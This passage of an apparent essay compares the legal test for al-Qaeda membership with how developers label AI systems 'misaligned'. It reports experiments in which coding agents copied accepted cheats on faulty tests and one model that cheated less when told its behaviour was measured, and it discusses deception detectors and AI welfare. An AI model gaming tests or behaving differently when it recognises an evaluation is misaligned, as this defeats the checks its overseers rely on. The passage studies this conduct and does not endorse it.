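But the model matters too. When Vaid put Claude Opus 5.5 in the same position, where it could see that a cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

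Teammates may not be the main cause of the cheating. When Vaid presented the cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate. When lone agents were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not told this. Both results suggest that apparent permission matters a lot. Having a working method also matters, since 59 of 172 agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they saw.

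The effect only partly carried over to new tasks. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. The cheating therefore depended more on what had happened earlier in the run than on the model, at least in these programming tasks, where Vaid had usually planted the first cheat.

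Courts use a man's companions as evidence that he was already part of al-Qaeda, but Vaid's experiments show that an AI agent's surroundings can cause its conduct. Evidence of such influence would not help most detainees, because a man whose friends persuaded him to join al-Qaeda has still joined it. It matters more for developers, who might do better to correct the shared record than to retrain the model.

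### A thousand systems

Even when a test for misalignment is good, most of the systems it flags can be aligned. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 of 1,000 AI systems are misaligned, and that a test catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. The test correctly flags 18 systems and wrongly flags 49, which is 5 percent of 980. Only 18 of the 67 flagged systems, about 27 percent, are misaligned.

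A flag from this test would therefore not meet the preponderance standard by itself, because a flagged system is more likely to be sound than misaligned. The result depends heavily on how common misalignment is. If 200 of the 1,000 systems were misaligned, the same test would flag 180 correctly and 40 wrongly, so about 82 percent of its flags would be right.

A second test with the same error rates would help if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. It would flag about 16 of the 18 misaligned systems again, but only two or three of the 49 others. But if both tests misclassify sarcasm as deceit, the second will repeat many of the first one's errors. The judges faced the same problem when they considered the guesthouse and the road that led to it as evidence.

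The example also assumes that there is a definite set of 20 misaligned systems. If evaluators adopted a broader definition, under which 30 of the 49 wrong flags counted as correct, then 48 of the 67 flags would be right, or 72 percent, although no system would behave differently. Until people agree on the definition, a developer cannot say how accurate its test is.

### How the labels compare

| | "Part of" al-Qaeda | "Misaligned" |
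|---|---|---|
| Functional signs | Training, travel, companions, weapons, services to the group | Deception, cheating, sabotage, help with misuse |
| Necessary sign | None, and taking orders is sufficient but not required | None that developers share |
| Outer limit | The purely independent freelancer | No common limit |
| What follows | The government may hold him until hostilities end | Anything from a line in a system card to a halt in training |
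| Who reviews it | A federal judge, who can order release | Mainly the developer, sometimes with outside reviewers |

The freelancer exception puts only a small limit on who counts as "part of al-Qaeda". Summerfield and colleagues suggest a limit for AI systems when they argue that merely following instructions should not count as scheming. That limit does not extend to misalignment in general, because Anthropic counts cooperation with a user's misuse as misalignment. OpenAI's broad use of the term also makes it hard to exclude simple incompetence, even though a model that gets a sum wrong has not departed from anyone's aims on purpose.

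The consequences of the label vary much more for AI systems than in detention cases. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a journalist that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. The company had paused training of one model for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold. Mowshowitz also reports that it withdrew an unreleased model from internal use for further testing. Anthropic, by contrast, released Mythos 5 after finding a low level of misaligned behaviour. A loose label is less dangerous when a developer can respond modestly to a doubtful finding, an option that a judge doesn't have after finding that a man was barely part of al-Qaeda.

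Outside review is weaker for AI systems than for detainees. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assesses the company's argument. The reviewers worked only from the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, whereas the government cannot veto a court's judgment. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The *Risk Report* also contains Claude's review of the assessment, although Claude is itself being assessed.

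### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike membership, which is a relation between a person and an organisation, misalignment is a tendency to behave in certain ways under certain conditions. It also comes in degrees. Anthropic reported separate measures for Claude Sonnet 5, including adherence to the constitution, resistance to misuse and risky behaviour that the model starts itself. Some improved and others got worse, a difference that the single label "misaligned" would have hidden.

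A disposition also concerns the future. Developers want to know what a model will do next, which is closer to the review board's question about present threat than to the court's question about membership at capture. Misalignment might therefore be more like the finding of dangerousness that *Awad* excluded from the court's inquiry.

Testers can run a model again under altered conditions, but a court cannot test whether Uthman would still have headed for the border in December 2001 with different companions. Retesting has limits, though, if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In an experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in 7 percent when the prompt included a line about measuring the agent's behaviour. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent.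 The author calls these results very tentative.

Developers can also apply a finding about one copy of a model to another. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 and expected Claude Fable 5's level of alignment to be similar, because the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Courts reason in a troublingly similar way when they infer a man's membership from that of his housemates, even though he and they are different people.

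Researchers can look inside a model for useful, if imperfect, evidence of a kind that judges lack about a prisoner's mind. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a grader scored whether a state such as awareness of being tested had shaped a choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43 percent of the test transcripts scored high on that measure, but objects that Anthropic did not estimate how far this awareness had changed the model's behaviour. Such readings can also mislead. Gupta and colleagues tested two deception detectors that work on internal activity, and these often reacted to harmless sarcasm or to a model reciting a deceptive line as an actor would.

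The largest difference is that a prisoner plainly has interests, while nobody knows whether an AI system does. In *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims argue that constraining, deceiving, watching or altering a system raises ethical problems if the system has welfare, just as doing so to a human or an animal would. MINT's review of recent research, *AI Welfare*, highlights their work. Moret's *AI Welfare Risks* (2025) argues that near-future systems may have welfare, and that restricting their behaviour or training them through rewards (reinforcement learning) could harm them.

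If AI systems have no interests, the 49 wrong flags in the invented example take up some of developers' time and perhaps deprive users of a useful product. If some systems do have interests, retraining or shutting down a wrongly flagged one might also harm that system. Even then, it is unclear who would be harmed, since the same model can run as thousands of copies at once, and stopping one leaves the others running.
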